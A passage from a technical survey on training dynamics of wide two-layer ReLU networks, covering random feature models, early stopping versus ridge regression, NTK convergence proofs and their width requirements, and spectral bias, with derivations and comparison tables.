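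Having m ≥ n allows an exact fit but does not ensure a good condition number. For that, K should be close to its infinite-width limit K_∞, the table of values K_a(x_i, x_j). Benson and colleagues draw the first-layer weights uniformly from the unit sphere and write C for the largest size of σ on [−1, 1], which is 1 for ReLU. They prove that if

m ≥ 10nC² log(2n/δ) / λ_min(K_∞)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest eigenvalue of K is more than half its limit and the largest is less than twice its limit. The condition number is then at most four times the limiting one. (For ReLU, unit-length weights make the kernel d times smaller than with normal weights of variance 1, so λ_min is d times smaller too.) E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, had an earlier condition of this kind, in which the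 width must grow at least like n² log n.

Both conditions are sufficient but probably far from necessary. With 500 examples and δ = 0.01, the first requires at least 57,000 units, however favourable the data. In experiments by Benson and colleagues, the condition number for ReLU had settled at its limit once m exceeded 10n.

Training only the last layer is enough to reach zero training loss for any labels, provided that the inputs are distinct, λ_min(K_∞) is positive and the width satisfies the bound. Zero training loss, even on random labels, therefore does not show that a network has learned useful features. Benson and colleagues report that their width requirement is much smaller than those in the proofs they compare it with, which cover networks with a trained first layer and require m of order n⁴/λ_min⁴ or more. When they did train the first layer, the condition number grew, so freezing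 it may speed up the final stage of training.

The condition on λ_min(K_∞) can fail for ReLU. Take the eight corners of a cube centred at the origin, scaled to unit length, and label each corner +1 or −1 according to the product of the signs of its coordinates. Opposite corners x and −x have opposite labels, and

max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x) = w·x

For a hidden unit with weights w, the sum over all eight corners of its response times the label is w·s, where s is the sum of the four corners with label +1. Since s is zero, this sum is zero for every w. Therefore Φᵀy = 0, and output weights that start at zero stay there during training. Adding hidden units or training the first layer does not help. Biases may solve the problem, because a bias acts as an extra constant coordinate of the input, so no two inputs can be exactly opposite. An activation avoids the failure on any distinct inputs if neither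 its even part nor its odd part is a polynomial. ReLU does not meet this condition because its odd part, z/2, is a polynomial.

### Slow deterioration near m = n

An exact fit can also be a bad one. By the formula for a(t), an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ eventually multiplies its share of the labels by 1/√λ_i = 1,000. Weights that large usually give wild predictions away from the training inputs, which is the source of the peak in test error at m = n. But the same eigenvalue also sets the speed, so this weight takes about 1/λ_i = a million units of time to grow. In general

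(1 − e^(−λt))/√λ ≤ √t

for every λ, so ‖a(t)‖ can never exceed √t ‖y‖, however badly conditioned K is.

Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model*, measured how long the damage takes. One experiment used 500 MNIST images of zeros and ones, ReLU features and a step size of 1/λ_max. The minimum-norm fit had a sharp peak in test error at m = n. After 10⁴, 10⁵ or 10⁶ steps of gradient descent the peak was almost absent, and it appeared clearly only from about 10⁸ steps. In a synthetic test with d = 10 and m = n = 500, the test error stayed low from about t = 10 to t = 10⁶ and approached that of the minimum-norm fit only after t = 10⁹. (Their loss is an average over examples, so their clock runs n times faster than the one above.)

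Severe overfitting is confined to a narrow range of widths. Near m = n, the smallest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to (1 − √(n/m))² for m > n, with n and m swapped for m < n. This factor is 0.002 at m = 1.1n and 0.086 at m = 2n. Ma and colleagues found much less overfitting at 0.9n and 1.1n than at n. At n/2 and 2n, the final test error was only a few times the lowest value reached during training, and at m = √n and n² they found no appreciable overfitting. In all these runs, larger final errors took longer to develop.

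Once the error has become small, it provably grows at most like the square root of the additional time. A sharper theorem, for a target equal to the kernel's leading eigenfunction, guarantees that the error stays on a low plateau from time c log n to time c n^(1/4), with the same constant c at both ends. This interval is empty for n = 500 and exists only above roughly 5,500 examples. The theorem identifies the right mechanism, but the evidence for a plateau lasting five orders of magnitude comes from the experiments.

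### Stopping early and the ridge penalty

Those experiments had no label noise. Noise makes stopping early more valuable, as an exact formula shows. Suppose the labels are Φa* plus independent noise of variance τ². Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that the expected squared distance between a(t) and a* is

Σ_i [ (v_i·a*)² e^(−2λ_i t) + τ² (1 − e^(−λ_i t))²/λ_i ]

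The first term is the signal not yet learned, which falls during training. The second is fitted noise, which rises to τ²/λ_i. If λ_i is below τ²/(v_i·a*)², full training gives a larger error along v_i than no training.

Stopping at time t does nearly the same thing as ridge regression, which adds a penalty ½μ‖a‖² to the loss. On the training set, early stopping multiplies the part of the labels along u_i by 1 − e^(−λ_i t), and the ridge penalty multiplies it by λ_i/(λ_i + μ). The natural match is μ = 1/t:

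| λ_i t | Share fitted when stopping at t | Share fitted with ridge, μ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

No single stopping time reproduces a ridge fit exactly, because setting the two shares equal gives a different time, log(1 + λ_i/μ)/λ_i, for each eigenvector. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) uses these times only for comparison, not for training. Even so, Ali and colleagues prove that the squared error above is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with μ = 1/t, at every t and for any features. If the target is random and spread evenly over all directions, and both methods are optimally tuned, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

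Which method is better depends on the target. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error of well-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge, and that on some problems it shrinks at a faster power of n. The table suggests a reason, since at λ_i t = 10 ridge still misses 9% of a component that early stopping has learned almost completely. If the target lies mostly along the large eigenvalues, ridge has to lower μ to fit it, which lets in more noise in other directions.

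*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a tuned penalty nearly attains the benchmark error and early stopping attains it only in degenerate cases. But that benchmark is the best ridge fit, so early stopping could at best have matched it. For random feature models, the difference between the two methods is usually small in practice, and the stopping time can be tuned without extra training runs because one run passes through all its values.

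### Test error at every moment of training

The formulas so far need the eigenvalues of a particular K. *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) avoids this by letting n, m and d grow together in fixed ratios. The inputs are normally distributed, and the labels are a linear function plus noise. In this limit each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise, so the activation affects the result only through the sizes of these two parts, which are about 0.5 and 0.3 for ReLU once its mean is subtracted. The training and test errors at any time are then integrals that can be evaluated numerically after solving a system of algebraic equations. The derivation assumes, without proof, that certain random quantities converge to their averages, but simulations agree closely with the results.

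For m close to n, the computed test error dips at times between 1 and 10 and later rises into the peak. For m far above n, it falls in two steps, the second long after the training error has settled. At least part of the second step comes from the random starting weights. The part of a(0) that does not affect the training outputs decays only through the small ridge penalty in the model, at a rate of 0.001 × n/m in the paper's example, which takes about 10,000 units of time at m = 10n. Starting at zero removes this contribution, so the second step is a poor reason to train longer.

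With m = 2n and more noise, the test error can also rise and fall in one long bump, as in some deep networks. The conditions for such effects are still under study. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) analyses a linear model, without random features, whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The signal emerges as the model learns the fast, high-variance directions, and is later lost in noise as it learns the slow ones. A signal of intermediate strength stands out from the noise only during a finite window of training. When all directions have equal variance, a signal that emerges from the noise stays distinguishable.

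### Stochastic gradient descent and momentum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using one example, or a small batch, at a time. A step on a single example x multiplies that example's error by 1 − ηk(x,x). Since k(x,x) is about ½ for ReLU and unit inputs, the step size must stay below about 4, whatever n is. Each step also disturbs the predictions on other examples, by an amount that depends on the current error. With a constant step size and a fresh example each time, the expected test loss R(t) therefore obeys an equation of the form

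R(t) = F(t) + ∫₀ᵗ G(t − s) R(s) ds

F(t) is the loss without this noise, and G(t − s) measures how much of the noise added at time s remains at time t. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) proves that an equation of this type holds for m random features, with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in m. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives the performance of SGD for linear regression, kernel regression and random features in a single calculation.

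Other recent work uses such equations to improve the training method, mostly on data whose kernel eigenvalues follow a power law, the setting used to explain scaling laws. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) studies momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one. Momentum with a constant fraction gives loss curves equivalent to those of SGD, and the gain comes from adapting the momentum to the size of the model. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the choice of step sizes over time as an optimal control problem. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) derives equations that describe a typical weight or error under full gradient flow as a random process. Bodin and Macris had left open how this approach relates to their own formulas.

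Wu and colleagues show that neither full gradient descent nor a single pass of SGD always generalises better, even when both are well tuned. When the eigenvalues of the feature covariance decay fast and smoothly, as in a power law, gradient descent's error is at most a constant factor larger than SGD's. But the paper also constructs problems where SGD's error is smaller by a factor that is a power of n. Its theorems assume that a linear change of coordinates makes the features independent. Random features do not strictly satisfy this when m exceeds d, because all m are functions of the same d inputs.

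## Proving convergence under the NTK parameterisation

Linear algebra solves the random feature model exactly because its Gram matrix never changes. Under the NTK parameterisation, training moves every weight, and the Gram matrix of the empirical tangent kernel, K̂(t), moves with them. The errors on the training set still obey

dr/dt = −K̂(t) r

but the solution in terms of fixed eigenvectors no longer applies. If an eigenvalue of K̂(t) fell to zero, the error along its eigenvector would stop shrinking and training could stall at a positive loss.

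Jacot and colleagues proved that, for smooth activations, the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant over any fixed stretch of training time, but their theorem does not specify how wide a real network has to be. Theorems for finite networks, as *From Approximation to Emergence* describes them, show that a sufficiently wide network reaches zero training error if its tangent kernel is well conditioned at the start and remains stable during training.

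### A circular argument

The kernel stays close to its initial value if the weights barely move. The weights barely move if the errors shrink quickly, because the errors drive the gradient. The errors, in turn, shrink quickly if the kernel stays close to its initial value. Proofs usually resolve this circularity with a bootstrap argument, which starts at t = 0, where the kernel is known, and shows that the weights never move far enough to change the kernel much.

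In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) proved convergence for the one-hidden-layer ReLU network with the factor 1/√m. Their main theorem covers training only the first layer, with each output weight a_j fixed at random to +1 or −1. E and colleagues later wrongly described the paper as freezing the first layer.

With the output weights fixed, only the first-layer part of the kernel remains. For unit-length inputs its Gram matrix H(t) has the entries

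H_ik(t) = x_i·x_k × (share of hidden units active on both x_i and x_k at time t)

At infinite width and t = 0 this becomes H_∞, the matrix with entries K_w(x_i, x_k). Du and colleagues prove that its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Opposite inputs count as parallel, so the condition excludes the cube whose corners no ReLU network without biases could fit.

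### The inequalities

**The start.** Each entry of H(0) is an average of m independent bounded terms. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from its mean, puts all n² entries within √(log(2n²/δ)/2m) of their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. The eigenvalues then shift by at most n times this amount, so

m ≥ 8n² log(2n²/δ)/λ₀² implies λ_min(H(0)) ≥ ¾λ₀

**Stability.** Suppose that no w_j has moved further than a distance R. A unit can have switched on or off for the input x_i only if |w_j(0)·x_i| < R. Since w_j(0)·x_i is a standard normal variable, this has probability at most 2R/√(2π), about 0.8R. An entry of H involves two inputs, so it changes by at most 1.6R on average, and the changes in all n² entries add up to at most 1.6n²R on average. By Markov's inequality, the total exceeds 1.6n²R/δ with probability at most δ. Keeping it below λ₀/4 gives

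R = 0.15 δλ₀/n² implies λ_min(H(t)) ≥ ½λ₀

**Decay.** While the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀,

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 rᵀHr ≤ −λ₀‖r‖²

and therefore ‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λ₀t/2) ‖r(0)‖.

**Distance.** Every example pushes w_j with a force of at most |r_i|/√m, so

‖dw_j/dt‖ ≤ (1/√m) Σ_i |r_i| ≤ √(n/m) ‖r(t)‖

Integrating the exponential over all time gives

‖w_j(t) − w_j(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ₀)

(The published lemma drops the 2, which affects only the constant in the final width.)

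Suppose m is large enough that this distance is less than R, and suppose some w_j first reaches distance R from its initial value at time t*. Before t*, every unit is within R of its initial value, so the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above ½λ₀ and the errors decay exponentially. But then w_j has moved less than R by t*, which is a contradiction. So no w_j ever reaches distance R, and the bounds hold for all time.

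The requirement that the distance be smaller than R becomes

m > 178 n⁵ ‖r(0)‖² / (λ₀⁴δ²)

With labels of ±1, ‖r(0)‖² averages 1.5n, because each output of the untrained network has variance ½. Markov's inequality bounds it by 1.5n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The width is then of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), as in the theorem of Du and colleagues, and the conclusion is

‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) ‖r(0)‖²

This convergence result holds for any bounded labels, including random ones. Du and colleagues extend it to training both layers, with the same decay rate but an extra logarithmic factor in the required width. Training the output weights adds K_a to the kernel, which cannot lower its smallest eigenvalue.

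They also prove convergence for ordinary gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n², where each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. For 1,000 examples and λ₀ = 0.1, η is about 10⁻⁷, whereas the corresponding linear model is stable up to at least 4/n = 0.004. The proof bounds the squared change in the outputs by η²n²‖r‖² and requires this bound to be smaller than the slowest possible decay, ηλ₀‖r‖². The small step comes from this estimate and is not a recommendation for training.

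### Training both layers without a width factor

Theorem 3.2 of E and colleagues covers other starting scales. Their network is f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x) with ReLU and no factor in front. Each w_j starts at a random point on the unit sphere, each a_j starts at +β or −β, and one learning rate applies to all weights. The loss L is averaged over the examples instead of summed. Both layers move, and each affects the speed of the other:

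|da_j/dt| ≤ ‖w_j‖ √(2L)

‖dw_j/dt‖ ≤ |a_j| √(2L)

Let λ_a and λ_b be the smallest eigenvalues of the infinite-width Gram matrices for the output weights and the first layer, each divided by n. While the Gram matrix stays well conditioned, the loss decays at rate m(λ_a + β²λ_b). Integrating the speeds bounds the movement of a_j by p times the largest value of ‖w_j‖ so far, and the movement of w_j by p times the largest value of |a_j|, where

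p = 4√L(0) / (m(λ_a + β²λ_b))

If p is at most ½, solving the two bounds together shows that a_j moves by at most 2p and w_j by at most 2p(p + β). Both shrink as the width grows, and the same contradiction as before closes the argument. With high probability,

L(t) ≤ e^(−m(λ_a + β²λ_b)t) L(0)

for all t, once m is of order n²/λ⁴ up to logarithms and the failure probability, where λ is the smaller of λ_a and λ_b. The term with λ_b is the harder one to control, because the first-layer kernel contains σ', which jumps when a unit switches. E and colleagues note that the dependence on the failure probability improves if σ' is continuous.

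The exponent also shows how much each layer contributes to convergence. At β = 1/√m, the usual size in the standard parameterisation, it equals mλ_a + λ_b, so the output weights dominate, as they did in the kernel mK_a + K_w. At β = 1, both layers contribute in proportion to their eigenvalues, but the initial output grows like √m. Neither choice exactly reproduces the NTK parameterisation, so the joint-training theorem of Du and colleagues is the appropriate citation for that setting.

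### How wide the theorems require a network to be

For unit inputs the diagonal entries of both kernels are at most 1, so after division by n the eigenvalue λ is at most 1/n. The width n²/λ⁴ is therefore at least n⁶, the same power as in the theorem of Du and colleagues. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.001, the largest possible value, this width is 10¹⁸ hidden units. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR10 it is at least 1.6 × 10²⁸, yet a network with 512 hidden units fitted almost all of their random labels. The actual λ is smaller still, because K_a(x,x) is only 1/(2d) when the first-layer weights are on the unit sphere. This multiplies the width by at least (2d)⁴, or 1.6 billion for d = 100.

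A case that can be worked out shows where some of the excess comes from. Take n = 1,000 perpendicular inputs, so that H_∞ is ½ times the identity, and assume that few units switch. Each error then decays independently at rate ½, and w_j moves by

(2/√m) √(Σ r_i(0)²)

where the sum runs over the inputs on which the unit is active. Since about half of them are, the movement is about 55/√m. At width 10,000 this is 0.55, while w_j starts with a length of at least 30. The general bound gives 4,900/√m, because it adds the pushes from the 1,000 examples as if they all pointed the same way. The distance falls only as the square root of the width, so overestimating it 89 times makes the required width 8,000 times larger.

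### Smoother activations and sharper bounds

Most of the remaining excess disappears if σ has a bounded second derivative, |σ''| ≤ B. Suppose again that only the first layer trains, and let J be the n × md table of gradients, so that H = JJᵀ. Let λ₀ now be the smallest eigenvalue of H(0). The weights move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖. While the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2,

d‖r‖/dt = −‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖ ≤ −√(λ₀/2) ‖Jᵀr‖

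Integrating both sides bounds the length of the whole path:

‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ √(2/λ₀) ‖r(0)‖

This bounds the movement of all the weights together, which is much stronger than a separate worst case for each unit. Along the path, J changes by at most B‖X‖ ‖W(t) − W(0)‖/√m, where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the n × d table of inputs. The smallest singular value of J starts at √λ₀ and may fall to √(λ₀/2), a drop of 0.29√λ₀. Putting these together, the argument closes when

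m ≥ 24 B² ‖X‖² ‖r(0)‖² / λ₀²

Since ‖X‖² is at most n, the required width is at worst of order n²/λ₀². If the inputs spread evenly over d < n directions, ‖X‖² is closer to n/d, and the number of first-layer weights, md, has to be of order n². This agrees with *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019), which proves convergence for smooth activations once the square root of the number of parameters exceeds n.

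Bounding the change in J instead of the change in JJᵀ reduces the width the proof requires. A change in J is multiplied by the size of J when it enters the Gram matrix JJᵀ, so a proof that bounds the Gram matrix can tolerate less change in J. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) uses this step to remove a factor proportional to 1/λ₀ from the required width for networks trained to satisfy differential equations. The required width still grows like 1/λ₀³.

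Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021) reduced the requirement below n² in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, while training all layers at once from a standard initialisation. Tsipory and colleagues point out that the stated condition, md of order n^(3/2), assumes bounded output weights and becomes n^(5/3) without this assumption. They give n² as the corresponding requirement for deep networks in the standard parameterisation. Earlier requirements for deep networks were much larger, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites one of n⁷. For classification with the logistic loss, the same paper credits Ji and Telgarsky with a width requirement that grows only as a power of log n.

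Tsipory and colleagues also sharpen the width condition at initialisation. For smooth activations, a width of order n, up to logarithmic factors and the data's own eigenvalue, already makes the initial tangent kernel well conditioned. Keeping it well conditioned during training requires more width. Their method, the noisy training with a weight penalty described earlier, does not require the weights to stay near their starting values. They choose the penalty so that, without any data, the weights would keep their initial distribution indefinitely. An inequality inspired by the second law of thermodynamics then bounds the average of any non-negative quantity at time t using only its behaviour at initialisation. A badly conditioned kernel is extremely rare at initialisation, so it remains rare later, however far the individual weights have moved.

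This freedom does not reduce the required width. To bring the expected loss below a fixed target, the theorem requires a width m of order n² for one hidden layer in the standard parameterisation, and n³ in the NTK parameterisation. The noise also keeps the loss above zero, although the paper proves that, for one hidden layer, switching the noise off after a suitable time can lead to zero loss.

Very narrow networks can reach zero loss when the inputs have many dimensions. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, train both layers of a ReLU network with the mean-field factor 1/m, starting each output weight at least as large in absolute value as the norm of its unit's first-layer weights. If the n training inputs are nearly perpendicular, 4 log(n/ε) hidden units suffice for zero loss with probability 1 − ε, which is 46 units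 for 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01. The loss falls as long as every example keeps one active unit whose output weight has the right sign, so the proof does not need a fixed kernel. Random inputs are nearly perpendicular enough once their dimension d is of order n². With 1,000 examples, even a 46-unit network would then have tens of millions of weights, so it is still overparameterised because of its input dimension.

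The table compares these results. It ignores constants, logarithms, failure probabilities and eigenvalues of the data.

| Result | Setting | Width | At n = 1,000 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU, first layer or both layers | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| E and colleagues | ReLU, both layers, start at ±β | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth activation | n²/d | 10,000 |
| Song and colleagues, exponent as corrected | both layers, standard initialisation | n^(5/3)/d | 1,000 |
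| Tsipory and colleagues | smooth activation, NTK parameterisation, added noise | n³ | 10⁹ |
| Dana and colleagues | ReLU, both layers, mean-field factor | log n | not covered, since d must be of order n² |

The smaller entries resemble widths used in practice only because they omit large factors. In the inequality derived above, setting B = 1, λ₀ = 0.1 and labels to ±1 raises the required width from 10,000 to about 36 million. These proofs therefore don't guarantee convergence for 1,000 examples at widths in the thousands, even where the exponent of n looks reasonable.

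Some recent theorems relax the width requirement but do not guarantee zero loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block near the output and allows a learning rate that does not shrink with the width. It guarantees convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient is small but the loss may not be.

### The decay rate is pessimistic too

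All the kernel proofs above bound the convergence rate using the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, which gives the right rate only for the worst-case labels. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR10 images. The actual loss fell quickly, while the loss curve guaranteed by the smallest eigenvalue was almost flat.

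They trace the difference to the labels. On CIFAR10, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, apart from the top few eigenvalues, while that of the errors was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue. The earlier example of two inputs a small angle θ apart shows why. Their difference is the slow direction, with an eigenvalue of order θ. If similar inputs have similar labels, the labels also differ only by order θ, so there is little to learn along that direction.

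Assuming this pattern for the errors, Marreddy and Liu prove that the loss after t steps of size η behaves like

Σ_i λ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t)

which followed the measured curve closely. The assumption is about natural labels. Random labels have no reason to avoid the small eigenvalues, and for them the old worst-case rate is more realistic.

### Measuring the drift

To show directly how the kernel moves during training, Jacot and colleagues trained ReLU networks of depth 4 (three hidden layers) at widths 500 and 10,000, with ten random initialisations each. The target was the product of the input's two coordinates, and training ran for 200 steps at a learning rate of 1.0. They plotted the tangent kernel between one fixed point on the unit circle and all the others, before and after training.

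Before training, the average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but it varied more between initialisations at width 500. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had barely moved at width 10,000. The plot covers one small task, so it supports the direction of the theory but gives little guidance on how wide a network must be for the constant-kernel approximation to hold on a harder task. Checking whether a particular network's kernel stayed nearly constant during training requires separate measurements.

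The kernel can change less in wider networks even if more units change state. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) study a network that trains only its biases, so its kernel changes only when a unit switches. They prove that at most about √m units switch on each input over a fixed training time. The number may therefore grow with the width m, but the share of units that switch and the change in the kernel both fall like 1/√m. The proof needs no condition on the smallest eigenvalue because the training time is fixed. Without a time limit, exponential decay of the errors keeps the total movement finite.

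Du and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained the first layer on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. In wider networks, a smaller share of units switched, the largest weight movement was smaller, and the loss fell faster. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on 512 MNIST digits, with a target that differed from the initial output along a single eigenvector of the kernel. Their wider networks also followed the predicted straight path more closely. The narrower ones, however, seemed to converge faster.

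Jacot and colleagues suggest that their narrower network trained faster because its kernel grew, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate. Du and colleagues found that wider networks trained faster, and attribute this to a more stable Gram matrix with a larger smallest eigenvalue. The two explanations are compatible because the targets differ. Fitting random labels depends on the smallest eigenvalues, which shrink most at small width, whereas the MNIST target lay along an eigenvector with one of the largest eigenvalues, where a growing kernel speeds up training. Faster training in a narrow network can therefore indicate that the fixed-kernel description is failing.

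## Comparing the two models on the same data

The training data are two orthogonal unit-length inputs with labels 1 and −1. The random feature model and the network in the NTK parameterisation start as the same very wide ReLU network, with the factor 1/√m and an initial output of zero, and both train at a learning rate of 1.

For two inputs at angle θ, the error patterns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), as in the earlier example with inputs 10° apart. Their eigenvalues are K(0) + K(θ) and K(0) − K(θ), where K is either model's kernel. The labels lie along (1, −1). When the inputs are 90° apart, this pattern decays at rate 0.500 − 0.159 = 0.341 in the random feature model, whose kernel is K_a, and 1.000 − 0.159 = 0.841 in the NTK network, whose kernel is K_a + K_w. The error falls to 1% of its initial size after 13.5 units of time in the random feature model and 5.5 in the NTK network.

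After training, both models output exactly 1 and −1 on the two inputs, but they differ elsewhere. At the point opposite the second input, the random feature model predicts 0.47 and the NTK network 0.19.

### Nearby inputs and real step sizes

The gap widens when the two inputs are close together.

| Angle between the inputs | Smallest eigenvalue, K_a | Smallest eigenvalue, K_a + K_w | Condition number, K_a | Condition number, K_a + K_w |
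|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.341 | 0.841 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 radian | 0.0024 | 0.021 | 408 | 95 |
| 0.01 radian | 0.000025 | 0.0016 | 40,000 | 1,200 |

For small angles, the smallest eigenvalue is about θ²/4 under K_a and θ/(2π) + θ²/2 under the sum of the two kernels. The θ/(2π) term comes from the jump in the tangent features and dominates as θ shrinks, though at 0.1 radian the θ²/2 term is still about a quarter of the total.

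Only a fraction θ/π of the units switch on or off between the two inputs, but the tangent features of those units differ by order 1. These differences add more to the squared distance between the two feature vectors than the order-θ differences in all the random features.

Comparing the eigenvalues at the same learning rate favours the NTK network, because the random feature model is stable at larger step sizes. The best fixed step size is 2/(λ_min + λ_max), and for two inputs the eigenvalues add up to 2K(0), so the best step is 2 for the random feature model and 1 for the NTK network, whatever the angle between the inputs. At an angle of 0.1 radian, gradient flow takes 1,880 units of time to reach 1% error for the random feature model and 222 for the NTK network, a ratio of 8.5. With the best step sizes, gradient descent takes about 940 and 220 steps, a ratio of 4.3, which is also the ratio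 of the condition numbers.

The condition number is also the fairer measure because some papers build a factor of 2 into their ReLU kernels, which doubles every eigenvalue but leaves the condition number unchanged. A claim that one model "trains faster" because its eigenvalues are larger may only reflect this convention.

The two models also need different amounts of computation per step. The random feature model can compute its n × m table of features once and reuse it, so a full gradient step takes about nm operations. The full network has to recompute its hidden units at each step, which takes about nmd operations. When d = 100 and the two models have the same width, the full network still needs more computation overall, even though it takes 4.3 times fewer steps.

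### Which functions come late

With many inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvectors are close to the values of the spherical harmonics at the inputs. These are polynomials that play the same role on the sphere as sines and cosines do on a circle. Harmonics of higher degree k oscillate faster. Degree 0 is constant, degree 1 is linear, and high degrees change sign over short distances. Every kernel that depends only on the angle between its inputs has these eigenfunctions, so the two models differ only in the eigenvalues.

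Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that, for even k, the eigenvalues of K_a + K_w fall like k^(−d), whereas those of K_a fall like k^(−d−2), an exponent they take from a 2017 analysis by Bach. The second exponent is easy to check from a single hidden unit. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives k^(−(d+2)/2) for the size of a ReLU unit's degree-k component. The kernel averages the product of two responses, so its eigenvalues scale as the square of this, k^(−d−2). The derivative of ReLU is less smooth than ReLU itself, so its components decay more slowly, by one power of k in each unit and two in the kernel.

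On a circle (d = 2) the closed forms can be integrated exactly. The eigenvalue for degree k is

μ_k = (1/π) ∫₀^π K(θ) cos(kθ) dθ

which for even k gives 2/(π²(k² − 1)²) for K_a and (k² + 3)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for K_a + K_w. These fall like k^(−4) and k^(−2), as the general result requires. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, the decay rates in training are very nearly 1,000 μ_k:

| Degree k | Rate, random features | Rate, NTK | Ratio |
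|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 203 | 304 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 125 | 250 | 2 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 78.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 1.06 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 0.0013 | 0.26 | 201.5 |

Both models learn constants and linear functions almost at once and rapid oscillations late, a pattern known as spectral bias. The bias is much stronger in the random feature model, which needs over 200 units of time to remove 99% of an error of degree 10, while the NTK network needs about 4. Adjusting for the step size changes this gap little, since the models' largest eigenvalues differ only by a factor of 1.5. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks learns the different eigendirections of the NTK at different rates, and supports the result with experiments on synthetic data.

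Neither model can learn harmonics of odd degree k ≥ 3, because the corresponding eigenvalues of both kernels are exactly zero. This follows from max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, which makes any sum of ReLU units without biases a linear function plus an even function. The tangent features have the same form. One example is the labelling of the cube's corners that no ReLU network without biases could fit, since the labels are proportional to the product of three coordinates, a harmonic of degree 3. When no two training inputs are opposite each other, both models can still fit such labels exactly, but their predictions at the opposite points will be wrong.

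Adding biases removes this restriction. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that, with biases initialised at zero, the NTK has no zero eigenvalues and its eigenvalues decay no faster than k^(−d).

Real data are not uniformly distributed on a sphere. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*, extend the NTK result to ReLU networks with biases, at least two hidden layers and inputs from a general distribution on d-dimensional space, provided its density falls off fast enough. They find that the i-th largest eigenvalue is of order i^(−(d+1)/d). This is the same decay as before in different notation. A bias acts as an extra input coordinate, so d becomes d + 1, and there are about k^d harmonics of degree up to k in d + 1 dimensions. Papers also differ on whether d is the dimension of the sphere or of the space around it, which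 shifts the exponents by one.

### Many input dimensions

The factor of k² between the two models' eigenvalues on the circle overstates how much they differ on high-dimensional data. On the sphere in d dimensions, the i-th largest eigenvalue falls like i^(−(d+2)/(d−1)) for random features and i^(−d/(d−1)) for the NTK. For d = 100, the exponents are 1.03 and 1.01. At i = one million, this difference in exponents accounts for a factor of only 1.3, so the constants matter more.

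Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, study the first-layer Gram matrix for random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, with n well above d and well below d². Its smallest eigenvalue approaches the variance of σ'(z) for a standard normal z, which is ¼ for ReLU. For ReLU, the Gram matrix in effect becomes that of a linear model plus ¼ times the identity matrix.

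The corresponding number for K_a is the part of E[σ(z)²] = ½ that the constant and linear components of ReLU leave over:

½ − 1/2π − ¼ = 0.091

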